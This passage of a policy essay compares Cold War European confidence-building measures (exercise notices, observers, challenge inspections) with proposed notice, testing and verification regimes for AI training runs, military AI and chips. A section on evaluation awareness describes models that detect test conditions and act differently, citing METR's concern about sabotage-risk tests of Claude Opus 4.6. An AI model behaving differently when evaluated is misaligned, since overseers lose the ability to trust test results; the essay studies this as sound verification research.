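Governments began giving notice within six weeks of signing the Final Act. Britain announced the 6,000 to 7,000 troops it was sending to NATO's Deep Express manoeuvre, which began in Turkish Thrace and the Aegean on 12 September 1975 (Hansard, 1975). Some governments announced more than they had to. By mid-1977 the neutral and non-aligned states had notified five manoeuvres, all with at least the required notice, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. At least four of these must have been voluntary, because the British defence secretary counted only one non-aligned manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops, the size above which notice was required (Hansard, 1978).

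| | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Neutral and non-aligned | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified, 1975–86 | 69, of which 36 below 25,000 troops | 28, of which 4 below 25,000 troops | Not given | Blackwill and Legro |
| In the calendar for 1987 | 17 | 25 | 5 | SIPRI |
| In the calendar for 1988 | 14 | 22 | 3 | SIPRI |
| In the calendar for 1989 | 11 | 17 | 3 | SIPRI |

The figures are inexact. The count for the Helsinki years comes from an American delegation's list that stops in 1985, and SIPRI's total for 1988 is 38, one less than the sum of its figures by bloc. For 1987 and 1988 together, Blackwill and Legro count 30 NATO exercises, close to SIPRI's 31, but only 36 Warsaw Pact exercises, while SIPRI's calendar figures add up to 47. On either count, the Pact announced more exercises in two years under the Stockholm rules than in the whole Helsinki period.

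Blackwill and Legro offer two explanations. The Warsaw Pact may have been holding many exercises of 13,000 to 25,000 troops all along, in which case the Helsinki threshold had left most of its training unannounced. Or Moscow may have been padding the list to advertise its new openness. American officials claimed to have evidence that the Pact was combining unrelated activities to make them large enough to notify. The calendar for 1989 gives some support to the second explanation. Seven of its 17 Warsaw Pact entries list between 13,000 and 13,500 troops, and an eighth lists only "more than 13,000". But an exercise of one reinforced division would involve about the same number of troops, so the clustering does not prove padding.

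Governments mostly kept to the deadlines. SIPRI counted 86 notified activities by December 1988 and knew of two late notices. Austria gave three days' warning of an exercise in February 1987, and in early October that year Yugoslavia announced one that began later that month. Nobody publicly complained about either. SIPRI relied on what governments chose to send it, so it could have missed other failures, but each state had 34 others reading its notices, and some of them had good reason to object.

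The rules on very large exercises affected NATO far more than the Warsaw Pact. NATO members submitted seven of the eight advance forecasts for 1988 and all of those for 1989 and 1990. The one Soviet exercise on these lists eventually involved 21,000 troops. NATO held large exercises because it had to practise moving armies across the Atlantic and the Channel and coordinating many national forces. The Soviet style of command could be rehearsed on a smaller scale. Any threshold for AI could affect the two sides just as unevenly if one trains larger models than the other.

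### What the AI proposals would announce

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests that Washington and Beijing notify each other of major training runs and of the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. His model is the 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which also covered warnings of planned missile launches. He does not say how large a run must be to count as "major" or how early the notice should come. He cites a 2023 American executive order as a domestic precedent. It required companies to report such runs to the US government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

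The comparison with missiles works better for weapons than for training runs. Radar operators see a missile launch within minutes and might take it for an attack, so a warning is immediately useful. Outsiders see nothing so alarming during a large training run, only a data centre drawing a lot of power, as it might when serving millions of customers. A rival would therefore learn something new from a notice of a training run, whereas a CSCE notice mostly explained activity the other side was going to see anyway. The training notice would also be harder to check, because satellite photographs of the building don't show what the chips are computing.

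Notice of new military systems is closer to the European practice. A defence ministry decides when to field a system and can set the date weeks ahead, and the hardware is often visible. Defining what counts as new is harder. A drone that has flown for years can acquire AI navigation through a software update, with no change that a foreign attaché could see. A rule limited to new types of hardware would miss this, but extending it to every update would produce many trivial notices. States could require notice only of changes in what a system may do without a human decision, such as choosing a route or selecting a target. This would be closer to what a neighbour wants to know, although it would depend heavily on the honesty of the state giving notice.

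Miotto proposes a voluntary exchange on military AI that would start long before deployment. It would build on the Vienna Document, under which states already share their doctrine, budgets, and medium- and long-term plans for the size, training and equipment of their forces. They report major procurement and construction programmes under way or due to start in the coming years. Where available, they also give estimates of research and development spending for the last two years of a five-year plan. Any state may ask another to clarify its entries, and officers and officials can discuss changes of doctrine at a regular high-level seminar.

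An exchange of plans and budgets resembles the annual calendar more than the 42-day notice. It would show a rival whether spending on autonomous drones had doubled, but not whether a squadron was about to arrive at the border. Governments already prepare these documents for their own use. The budget line is the weak point, because a ministry that buys a general-purpose model from a company may record the purchase as office software or pay for it out of a programme with a different name.

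### Testing a threshold of 10^26 operations

A rule on training runs needs a number, and the obvious candidate is the one in the 2023 executive order, 10^26 operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. How long such a run lasts depends on the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed the developer manages to use. Assume 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, with 40% of that capacity in use:

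100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The next table varies the number of chips and the size of the run and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 operations | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
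| 10^27 operations | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

The 29-day run is shorter than Stockholm's 42-day notice period. Most military exercises were shorter still, so this alone does not make the period unworkable. But armies plan large exercises many months ahead, while a developer may redesign a run, or abandon and restart it, within days. If every restart required another 42 days' notice, 100,000 expensive chips could stand idle, or do other work, for longer than the run would take. A missed notice would also be harder to put right. A government that learned of an unannounced run ten days after it began would have less than three weeks to ask about it before the model was finished. Unlike an exercise, which ends with the troops returning to barracks, a training run leaves the developer with a model that it can keep and copy.

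The more serious problem is that a threshold based on the number of operations may miss the most capable models. A developer with better algorithms gets more capability from each operation, so it could match its rivals' largest models while staying below 10^26. A rule set at that level would not require the developer to announce the training run.

A force of 13,000 soldiers had about the same military significance in 1990 as in 1986, so the CSCE states could leave that threshold unchanged for years. A compute threshold goes out of date much faster. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the run would take under four days on the same 100,000 chips. The parties could lower the threshold to keep up, but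 the CSCE states took eleven years to revise their first one, and each reduction would also bring in more runs that worry nobody.

Negotiators would also have to decide which computing operations count toward the threshold. Developers keep training a model after its first long run, and may use one model to produce training data for another. The Stockholm Document dealt with a similar problem by allowing two brigades to count together even if they belonged to different divisions. An AI rule could add up all the computation that goes into one model, but the developer would have to keep the records, and its government would have to trust them.

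A compute threshold could still be useful if the parties treated it as a rough measure of effort. It is simple, developers know roughly how much compute a run will need before it begins, and a company cannot use 10^26 operations by accident. States might also borrow Stockholm's rule on the concentration of forces and announce any new data centre above a certain number of chips. These announcements would show a rival what the other side could train without revealing what it was training, and satellites could at least confirm that the buildings exist.

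### Announcing capabilities or deployments

One way to address the problem of efficient models is to base announcements on what a model can do. The parties would agree on a list of worrying abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software without human help. If a model passed the test for one of these abilities, its developer would have to tell its government, which would tell the other side. This would cover small but dangerous models while exempting large, harmless ones.

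An announcement based on a model's abilities could at best give advance notice of its release, not of the training run, because developers often discover those abilities only by testing the model after training, as Shoker and colleagues observed. The two sides would also need a common test, which in some fields would itself be sensitive. A good test of a model's ability to break into computers, for example, contains a lot of information about how to do it. Announcing that a new model can break into well-defended networks may also sound more like a threat than reassurance. A government could exaggerate such an ability to deter its rival or understate it to keep an advantage, and satellite images would not help the rival detect either.

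Deployment is easier to date. A government could give notice before an army fields an AI-enabled system, or before a company releases a model above some level of ability. By Miotto's account, the Vienna Document already requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to arrange a demonstration for the other states. Deployment seems to be the most workable of the available triggers for military systems. For general-purpose models it leaves a large gap, because a company can use a model internally for months, for instance to write code or speed up its own research, before it sells access to anyone. A rival that mainly fears a sudden lead in AI research would want to hear about that internal use. A rule could require notice at the first substantial internal use, but outsiders would have almost no way to tell if the notice came late.

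These triggers can be combined, much as the Stockholm states required notice based on the number of either troops or tanks. A government might report large data centres and expected training runs once a year, and give specific notice of military deployments and of models that pass an agreed test. Adding categories would reduce omissions, but governments would have to negotiate more definitions and disclose more information that companies would rather keep private.

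### Whether notice would speed up a race

Horowitz and Scharre feared that a military expecting its competitor to move first would cut short its own testing. Advance notice of a training run could make this worse by giving the rival a date to beat. If a laboratory had the 100,000-chip cluster in the calculation above and its code ready when a 42-day notice arrived, it could finish a run of the same size 13 days before the announced run began. Notice of military exercises created no such incentive, because the Soviet Union gained nothing by holding its manoeuvres before NATO's.

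Few laboratories would be that ready, and the effect of a notice depends on what the rival already believes. A government that assumes its competitor is always training the largest model it can has no new reason to hurry when it hears of an ordinary run. If it has been overestimating the competitor's runs, an honest figure might slow it down. But notice of an exceptionally large run would confirm its fear. Rival governments are not publicly known to have exchanged such notices, so there is no record to show which effect would be stronger. The CSCE record is little help, because no government gained a lasting advantage by finishing a military exercise first.

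The danger seems greatest when one side sends a precise notice shortly before a run. A yearly exchange would carry less risk. If both governments handed over their lists on the same day, as the CSCE states could with their November calendars, neither could plan its list around the other's. They could state the size of each run in broad bands, give a three-month window for the start, and leave out the methods, which a competitor would most like to copy. But such entries would be hard to check. Company plans also change within the year, so both governments would often have to send corrections, and a rival might struggle to tell an ordinary schedule change from an attempt to hide something.

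## Inviting the rival's observers

A notice is only a government's own description of what its army is about to do. Other governments can learn more by sending officers to watch, although the host decides much of what those officers see.

Under the Helsinki Final Act, the host also decided which governments to invite, how many visitors could come and under what conditions. It could therefore invite friendly neighbours and leave out the rival that most wanted to attend. Those who did attend may not have learned much. Lundin recalls that these visits offered good food but very little information.

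The Stockholm Document made invitations compulsory from 1 January 1987. A host had to invite all 34 other states to any notifiable exercise or concentration of at least 17,000 troops, and to any amphibious landing or parachute drop of at least 5,000. (The transcription published by the CVCE, an online archive on European history, gives the first figure as 7,000. That is a misprint, and the U.S. Department of State's copy has the correct number.)

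States had to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more, but the threshold for inviting observers was higher, so they could keep some announced exercises closed. The number of tanks could also trigger the notice requirement, but not the observer requirement. A Soviet division exercising with 12,500 soldiers and 300 tanks had to be announced, but no foreign officer had a right to watch it. At least seven of the 17 Warsaw Pact exercises in the calendar for 1989 were too small to require observers, while NATO's largest exercises, such as Certain Challenge with 128,500 troops, were far above the threshold.

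Alerts called without advance notice to the troops were another exception. The host had to invite observers only if the alert lasted more than 72 hours, and only for the period after the first 72. A government could therefore put a large force into the field for three days without foreign observers.

The state where an exercise took place had to invite the observers. West Germany was responsible for the invitations to Caravan Guard 88, although the listed troops were American and Canadian. Such a host could delegate some of the work to the state running the exercise, as long as the invitation explained who was responsible for what.

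### From the invitation to the last day

The earlier example was a division with 18,000 troops and 320 tanks that starts an exercise on 1 June 1988. Suppose it assembles over several days and goes home in stages.

| Date in 1988 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Last day for the notice, and the invitations go out with it |
| 11 May | Replies are due, 21 days later, with the observers' names and ranks |
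| 1 June | The exercise begins with 9,000 troops in the field |
| 4 June | Strength passes 17,000, and observers must be able to watch from now on |
| 9 June | Strength falls below 17,000 for the last time, and the host may end the programme |
| 12 June | The last units return to barracks |

If a government does not reply by 11 May, the host may assume that it is sending nobody. Each state may send two observers, so the host may have to look after up to 68 people. Observers may be soldiers or civilians, including embassy staff, and they have diplomatic immunity. Soldiers normally wear uniform. The observers' governments pay for travel to the capital or another meeting point, and the host provides transport, food and lodging from there.

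The observers in this example miss the first three days and the journey home, when a neighbour might most want to know whether every unit is leaving. If the planners had cut the force to 16,900 troops, they would still have had to announce it, but they could have kept all observers away.

### What the host had to show

Under the Stockholm text, observers are to confirm that the activity is not threatening and that it matches the notification. The host therefore begins with a briefing on the exercise's purpose and phases and on any changes since the notification. It hands out a daily schedule and a map on which one centimetre represents at most five kilometres. It must also brief the observers every day and tell them where they are.

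The host must also let observers watch the major combat units of each division taking part and, "whenever possible", visit some units and talk to commanders and soldiers. Observers can ask for changes to the programme, and they must be able to contact their embassies. The host must treat all observers equally, so it cannot give its allies a fuller tour than its rivals.

Observers must follow the host's instructions and travel in the host's vehicles. They may use their own binoculars if the host has examined and approved them. The host can keep them out of restricted locations, installations and defence sites without giving a reason. A government that wants to choose the place and time itself has to request an inspection.

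Under these rules, two officers could check whether the divisions listed in the notice were there and whether the exercise looked like the one described in the briefing, but they could not count 18,000 soldiers.

### Demonstrating an AI-equipped weapon

An observer at a training run would see rows of computers and learn very little, so the AI proposals mostly concern other things that could be observed. Miotto sets aside the Vienna Document's chapter on observing military activities because states would probably find it too sensitive and intrusive. He prefers the rule that a state must demonstrate new types of major weapons, and suggests extending it to weapons that contain AI.

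Miotto's example is an armoured vehicle that finds its own way. The host would show visitors how the vehicle plans a route and changes it when something blocks the path, and would explain what it can do that earlier versions could not. Visitors would not receive the software, the algorithm or the training data. Afterwards, they could use the OSCE's regular security meetings to discuss what they saw. Miotto admits this would be limited in scope, but thinks it would give some insight into how the host intends to use AI.

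The proposal's main attraction is that states might want to carry it out. Miotto expects them to refuse to demonstrate cyber capabilities but sees a motive for showing off a clever vehicle, even to adversaries. That motive is also a problem, because a government that wants to advertise its progress will choose the most impressive display it can manage, which may leave its neighbours more worried than before.

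A more useful demonstration would focus on control. The host could cut the vehicle's radio link and let the visitors see whether it stops, turns back or carries on. It could also show when an operator has to approve a decision and what happens if the operator does nothing. Neighbours need this information to interpret a strange incident at the border, and it reveals little about how the navigation works. Even so, the visitors would see only one vehicle, on a course the host had picked, running software the host could replace the following week.

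### Rehearsing a crisis on paper

Governments can also observe each other without showing any equipment. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis and explain what they would do at each stage. Shoker and colleagues recommend such exercises for accidents involving AI, because each side can learn the other's emergency procedures and notice dangers it had not thought of.

Suppose a joint exercise begins with an autonomous patrol boat ramming a fishing vessel from the other country. Two teams in separate rooms get incomplete reports, a few minutes apart, and have to decide whom to call and whether to put forces on alert. Without opening its laboratories, each side learns which office would take the call and how long the other needs to find out whether its own boat malfunctioned.

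Getting rivals to attend is difficult. Shoker and colleagues warn that where trust is low, even simulations can be hard to organise. They cite Locked Shields as a precedent for a large exercise. It brought together more than two thousand cyber experts from 32 countries in 2022, but NATO's cyber defence centre hosted it and the participants were not adversaries. For competitors, they suggest unofficial meetings, where participants can speak without committing their governments. This makes attending easier, but the other side can conclude less from what it sees, since a retired general's calm response does not show what a serving general would do.

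### Watching a model take a test

A third counterpart, for general-purpose models, is joint red teaming. Developers red team a model by deliberately trying to make it do something dangerous or reveal an unexpected ability, and Shoker and colleagues propose that rivals do this together. They argue that a developer's written account of a model is not enough between rivals, who may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report its abilities, and that outsiders often cannot access the model to check. They add that the testers need little background in machine learning, so diplomats and officers could take part.

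Britain's AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before their release and works with developers including Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, according to a ministerial answer published by the UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic* (2026). This shows that a company can let a foreign state test its models, but Britain is a close ally of the United States.

American export rules are an obstacle to inviting a rival's observers because they restrict sharing some technical information with foreigners, including some with both civilian and military uses. Shoker and colleagues report that many laboratories avoid the problem by red teaming only with information that the rules do not cover. An American company could do the same with a Chinese observer present, but the observer would then miss some of the tests most closely related to weapons, which matter most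 to another government.

The two sides could instead share their testing methods. Shoker and colleagues point out that safety research is partly separate from performance research, so a developer can publish a way of testing models without explaining how to build a better one. Each government would then know what the other tests for, though it would still have to trust the other's reported results.

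### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show that an outsider can see a great deal, though little of it may reach anyone else. METR wanted to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which a rival government would want to know.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would see the material and publish their conclusions.

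Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

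Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

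The access still had some value, because METR could publish its own judgment rather than only observe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on private material, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

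Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under narrower terms in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, but it redacted nothing. The review with deeper access lost most of its key evidence to redaction, so an unredacted review may only mean that the reviewers saw nothing worth removing.

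A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full version. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If an allied parliament has this much trouble getting the full report, Beijing should not expect to receive it.

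More basically, the arrangement would be hard to copy between rivals because a government's observer reports to that government, and the host cannot redact what the observer remembers. Redaction works with METR because METR controls what it publishes and has agreed to leave things out. A host would therefore show a rival's officials much less than Anthropic showed METR. If the two governments could find an evaluator they both trusted, it could see the sensitive material and give each of them only its conclusions. They could also give it METR's right to disclose what the host had withheld and whether it mattered, which Stockholm's observers lacked when a host closed a site to them.

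### If the host stages the show

The usual complaint about observers is that they see what the host wants them to see. The Stockholm rules do little to prevent this, because the host designs the programme, guides the visitors and chooses which units they visit. An army preparing an attack would be unlikely to include its ammunition convoys.

But the host also has to explain the exercise. By the end of the first briefing, it has told officers from as many as 34 countries the exercise's purpose, its phases and any changes from the notification. If it says that the division will go home on Friday, their governments can check satellite pictures on Saturday and compare what they have learned. A host that wants to lie needs a story that fits the notification, what observers are shown and what its army does next. It can still lie, but it then has more statements to defend if something goes wrong.

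I find this reply convincing for armies because

 other governments can usually see, within days, whether the story was true. It is weaker for AI. A government that demonstrates a vehicle stopping when it loses contact has made a public statement about its design, and a vehicle that later drives on across a border would contradict it in plain view. A government that lets visitors watch a model refuse to help with a cyberattack has also made a statement, but it could use a different version of the model the next day without anyone outside noticing.

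The host could partly address this by giving the visitors a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files do. The visitors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use, but only if the host also let them compute that second fingerprint.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

Staging normally requires a host who intends to deceive, but an honest host can mislead observers about an AI model by accident. Some models detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. These signs are in the material that testers give the model, such as an implausibly convenient password or a company that does not seem to exist, so the observers' presence in the room makes no difference.

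The problem has already come up in outside reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR's disagreements with the report included a concern that evaluation awareness might weaken the tests of whether the model behaved as intended. METR had this concern even after reading the unredacted report, and watching the tests in person would not have removed it.

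Soldiers no doubt behave better when they know foreign officers are watching. This did little to undermine the CSCE rules, because the observers were there mainly to check which units were present, where they were and what they were practising. The same effect would matter more in a model test, where behaviour is almost all there is to observe.

How much observers learn from a test depends on the result. If a model breaks into a well-defended network that the host has not rigged, they learn that it can. If it refuses or fails, they learn much less, because it might act differently in ordinary use. Observed tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, which is a drawback for a measure meant to reassure.

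Testers can reduce the problem by making their scenarios more like real work, or by letting the visitors choose from a large set of tests at the last minute, which would also make staging harder. Records of what a model did in actual use would be better evidence than either. But those records would contain customers' private data or, for a military system, details of operations, and few hosts would hand those to a rival.

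## Inspection on demand

Under the Stockholm Document, a government that requests an inspection chooses the area and the date, and the host must admit the team within 36 hours. No Soviet government before Gorbachev's would agree to such inspections, and without them the conference could not have met the Madrid requirement that its measures be verifiable.

### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

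The Soviet Union once proposed on-site inspection. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov 1990), a study by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, traces the proposal to a draft disarmament treaty of March 1928, which would have sent international inspectors to any state reasonably suspected of cheating. Most Western governments rejected the draft a year later. The US government had already instructed its delegates that it would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies.

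By the 1950s the two sides had swapped positions on inspection. The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons and thought inspectors would mainly identify targets. It rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" plan, under which each side could fly over the other's territory, arguing that the United States could use the pictures to aim its bombs. Moscow held that disarmament had to come first and that inspection would be harmless once states had scrapped their weapons. Kokeyev and Androsov explain that this ruled out inspection for confidence-building measures, because such measures do not scrap any weapons. A government that doubted a notification could use its national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other ways of watching from outside.

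The objection should be taken more seriously than it usually is, and it applies to AI. If two governments agree to announce their training runs without limiting what they train, an inspector who visits a data centre learns about a capability that the host's rival may then copy or attack.

Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the change of policy to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and Grinevsky, the ambassador in Stockholm, who together overcame the opposition of the KGB and the military. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West but had no concrete plan for getting them. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience and relied on his officials' views, which gave Grinevsky unusual freedom. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a declassified American assessment, describes Shevardnadze's appointment as a way for Gorbachev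 to tighten his personal grip on arms control.

The Soviets took more than a year to agree to inspections. Gorbachev made a spectacular declaration on disarmament in January 1986, but Hotta finds that Soviet diplomacy changed little afterwards, and that the foreign ministry and the General Staff kept fighting behind the scenes. Hotta also denies that the nuclear accident at Chernobyl that April was decisive. Chernobyl would otherwise be the obvious precedent for expecting an AI disaster to make secretive governments open their laboratories.

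At the end of August, Moscow sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, to announce the concession. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, he addressed the conference in civilian clothes, as first deputy minister of defence, and then put on his uniform to take questions from the press. No chief of the General Staff had visited a Western country before. The army would also find it harder to disown a concession that its own chief had announced.

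Under his terms, the Soviet Union would accept only two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, and none over restricted military areas. NATO wanted five a year in aircraft from a neutral country, with a navigator from each side. Western diplomats feared that a host could thwart an inspection by supplying a defective plane, and in early September they warned that this dispute might prevent the whole agreement, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. The negotiators settled on three inspections a year and left the two governments involved to agree on the aircraft each time.

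Inspection was the last obstacle of principle. In the final three days, however, East and West argued mainly about how many troops should trigger notice and observation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

### From the request to the report

A government that doubts another state is complying with the agreed measures may request an inspection. It must give its reasons, but the host may not delay the visit by disputing them. This is probably the cleverest part of the procedure, because having to state a reason discourages frivolous requests, and since nobody has to rule on that reason, the host cannot contest it for two weeks while withdrawing its tanks.

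The request must also give the coordinates of the area, where the inspection will begin, the preferred point of entry, and whether the team wants to work on the ground, from the air or both. Suppose a government sends a request at 08:00 on a Monday, and its team needs five hours to travel from the border to the area.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The request goes to the host, and all the other states hear of it without delay |
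| Tuesday, 08:00 | Deadline for the reply, which has to be yes unless the host has used up its quota |
| Tuesday, 20:00 | Deadline for letting the team into the country |
| Wednesday, 01:00 | The team reaches the area, and its 48 hours begin |
| Friday, 01:00 | The inspection ends |

The host therefore has up to 41 hours between the request and the inspectors' arrival. In that time it could tidy a camp or move a battalion, but it could hardly send home a division with 300 tanks without filling the roads.

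The team has at most four inspectors, who may split into two pairs. They bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. If one pair flies and the other drives, the host must provide radio contact between them. The inspectors choose the aircraft's route, height and speed, and may ask to leave the planned route for a closer look. One of them may read the navigation instruments at any time, which makes it harder for the crew to mislead them about where they are. Officers of the host country go with them everywhere.

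The host may still close off sensitive points, and it need not let anyone inside its vehicles, aircraft, ships or defence installations. But the Stockholm Document requires these closed areas to be as few and as small as possible, and forbids states from using them to hide a notifiable activity. Foreign forces in the area are open to inspection too, so a Soviet team in West Germany could look at American units. The inspecting government then sends a report to all the states, including the one it inspected.

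### Three visits a year

No state has to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. The United States could therefore inspect the Soviet Union once a year, and two other states could each do the same. The Soviet Union could then refuse further inspections until the next calendar year.

Under the quota, three Warsaw Pact countries could have inspected the Soviet Union early in the year and left no inspections for NATO. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, Italy and Hungary closed this loophole by formally stating, on behalf of NATO and the Warsaw Pact respectively, that members would not inspect their own allies.

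Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year, so the Soviet Union, with by far the largest territory, had the same quota as Luxembourg. An alliance's total depended on how many members it had inside the zone. The Warsaw Pact's seven members had to accept up to 21 inspections a year between them, and NATO's 14 European members up to 42.

Three visits could not prevent a surprise attack on that scale, and Lundin says prevention was not their main purpose. He calls inspection a breakthrough in principle, which created confidence that governments intended to keep their promises. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, went further, saying no state could now mass forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and mandatory inspection. That was true only if another government noticed the buildup and the state had not yet received its full quota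 of inspections.

Governments usually relied on satellites to notice military activity. The Stockholm text covers satellites in one sentence, which recognises that national technical means "can play a role" in monitoring. In practice, governments used satellite images to decide where to send inspectors. A team of four could not search European Russia, but it could visit a wood where a satellite had photographed 200 tanks. A small neutral state without satellites had the same right to inspect as the United States but knew much less about where to go.

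### What the inspectors found

American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk, in Soviet Belorussia, at the end of August 1987, a year after Akhromeyev's speech. Other governments soon used the right too. From 12 to 14 August 1988, four West German officers inspected Soviet and East German troops exercising in East Germany. The Warsaw Pact had announced the exercise, so the inspectors were checking the accuracy of the announcement rather than uncovering a hidden exercise.

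Joseph Schärli, who had taken part in the negotiations, reviewed the first 18 inspections. The reports suggested that the governments had wanted to apply the rules properly in every case, though he also mentions occasional rumours that some inspections had not reflected the spirit of the agreement. Kokeyev and Androsov, writing after about three years of practice, acknowledge some early difficulties but report no gross violations. In December 1990 a British minister told parliament that challenge inspection had become "a routine and regular part" of carrying out the agreement (Hansard 1990).

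This is a good record, but it supports only limited conclusions. Governments wrote the reports and had diplomatic reasons to be polite. The visits were few compared with the 86 activities that states had notified by December 1988, and they took place while East-West relations were improving rapidly. As far as anyone knows, no state was trying to hide an invasion force in those years, so the visits did not test whether inspectors could find one.

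In September 1986, Western military experts expected the Warsaw Pact to announce about 80 manoeuvres a year, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the Pact's calendar for 1987 listed 25. The experts may have overestimated how much the Pact exercised, or its armies may have been training in units just below the threshold. Three visits could do little to settle which was true, because inspectors could look at only one suspicious area at a time and had no way to count exercises they had not been told about.

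The most valuable result was probably that inspections became routine. In 1985 a foreign officer with a camera in a Soviet exercise area would have been treated as a spy, but three years later he could be there by right, with a Soviet escort. Once inspections were routine, other governments would notice if a government stopped admitting inspectors.

### What an AI inspection would look for

A Stockholm inspector had the simple task of checking whether a notice was roughly right about the number of troops, tanks and guns in a given place. An AI inspector would need an equally definite statement to check, and the choice of statement determines how much the host has to reveal.

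Suppose a government has announced that a company will use 100,000 chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take about 29 days on the assumptions used earlier. An inspector can count the chips by looking at the machines, but needs records of what the machines have done to check the number of operations. If the government has also promised that the model cannot break into well-defended networks, the inspector needs the model itself. Each of these checks brings the inspector closer to what the company most wants to protect.

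Miotto thinks that governments will refuse well before the last step, because they usually put military power ahead of software transparency. Experts are also unsure how to test military AI, so inspectors might not know how to evaluate the software even if the host handed it over. He would therefore exempt the software from inspection and focus on the military hardware that contains it and on how states deploy it.

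He uses "hardware" to mean drones and armoured vehicles, and in that sense his advice fits the Stockholm procedure very well. If a satellite shows 40 new drones at a border airfield, four inspectors can count them, photograph them and ask what they are for. They cannot tell how the drones choose a route, but tank inspections had a similar limit, since inspectors did not read the crews' orders. The weakness, which notices of new hardware share, is that software updates are invisible from outside.

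For general-purpose models, the hardware is the chips, and people who believe that states could verify an AI agreement put most of their hopes there. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, as well as a great deal of electricity and a large building. Optimists argue that inspectors can account for these physical things and use them to learn about the computation without reading any software. Like Miotto, they expect the software to stay closed. The disagreement is over whether outsiders can learn enough without it.

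### Visits, chip accounts and records

Proposals for verifying AI agreements combine visits to data centres with records of where the chips are and what they have computed. Companies already have much of the underlying data because they need it for their own business, but very little of it would yet convince a rival government.

| Method | What exists | What states would still need |
|---|---|---|
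| Data-centre visits | Companies admit auditors, contractors and some customers | A right of entry, rules on what the host may cover up, and legal power over private owners |
| Chip accounting | Serial numbers, sales records and shipping records | A register that both sides trust, with resales and scrapped chips, and a way to detect swapped labels |
| Records of computation | Developers' logs and saved copies of unfinished models; some chips can sign a statement about the software they have loaded | Logs that the owner cannot alter, and a way to check them without exposing the model |

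Chip accounting is the most promising of these, because an inspector can check a sample. Assume that a register places 100,000 chips in one data centre, and that the owner has secretly moved 10,000 of them to another site. An inspector who picks 30 entries at random and asks to see those chips will find at least one missing with a probability of

1 − 0.9^30 = 0.96

If the owner has moved only 1,000 chips, the same confidence takes about 300 checks. At two minutes a chip, these would take one pair of inspectors ten hours. But a diversion this small hardly matters, because 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years for a run of 10^26 operations.

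The sample can't reveal chips that never entered the register. A government could buy them through front companies, or make its own and leave them out. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' production records to detect these chips, and some of those records belong to companies in third countries that might not have signed any agreement.

A record of computation could show what the chips were doing. During a training run, developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. An inspector could choose two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. If this produces the second copy from the first, that part of the record is probably genuine.

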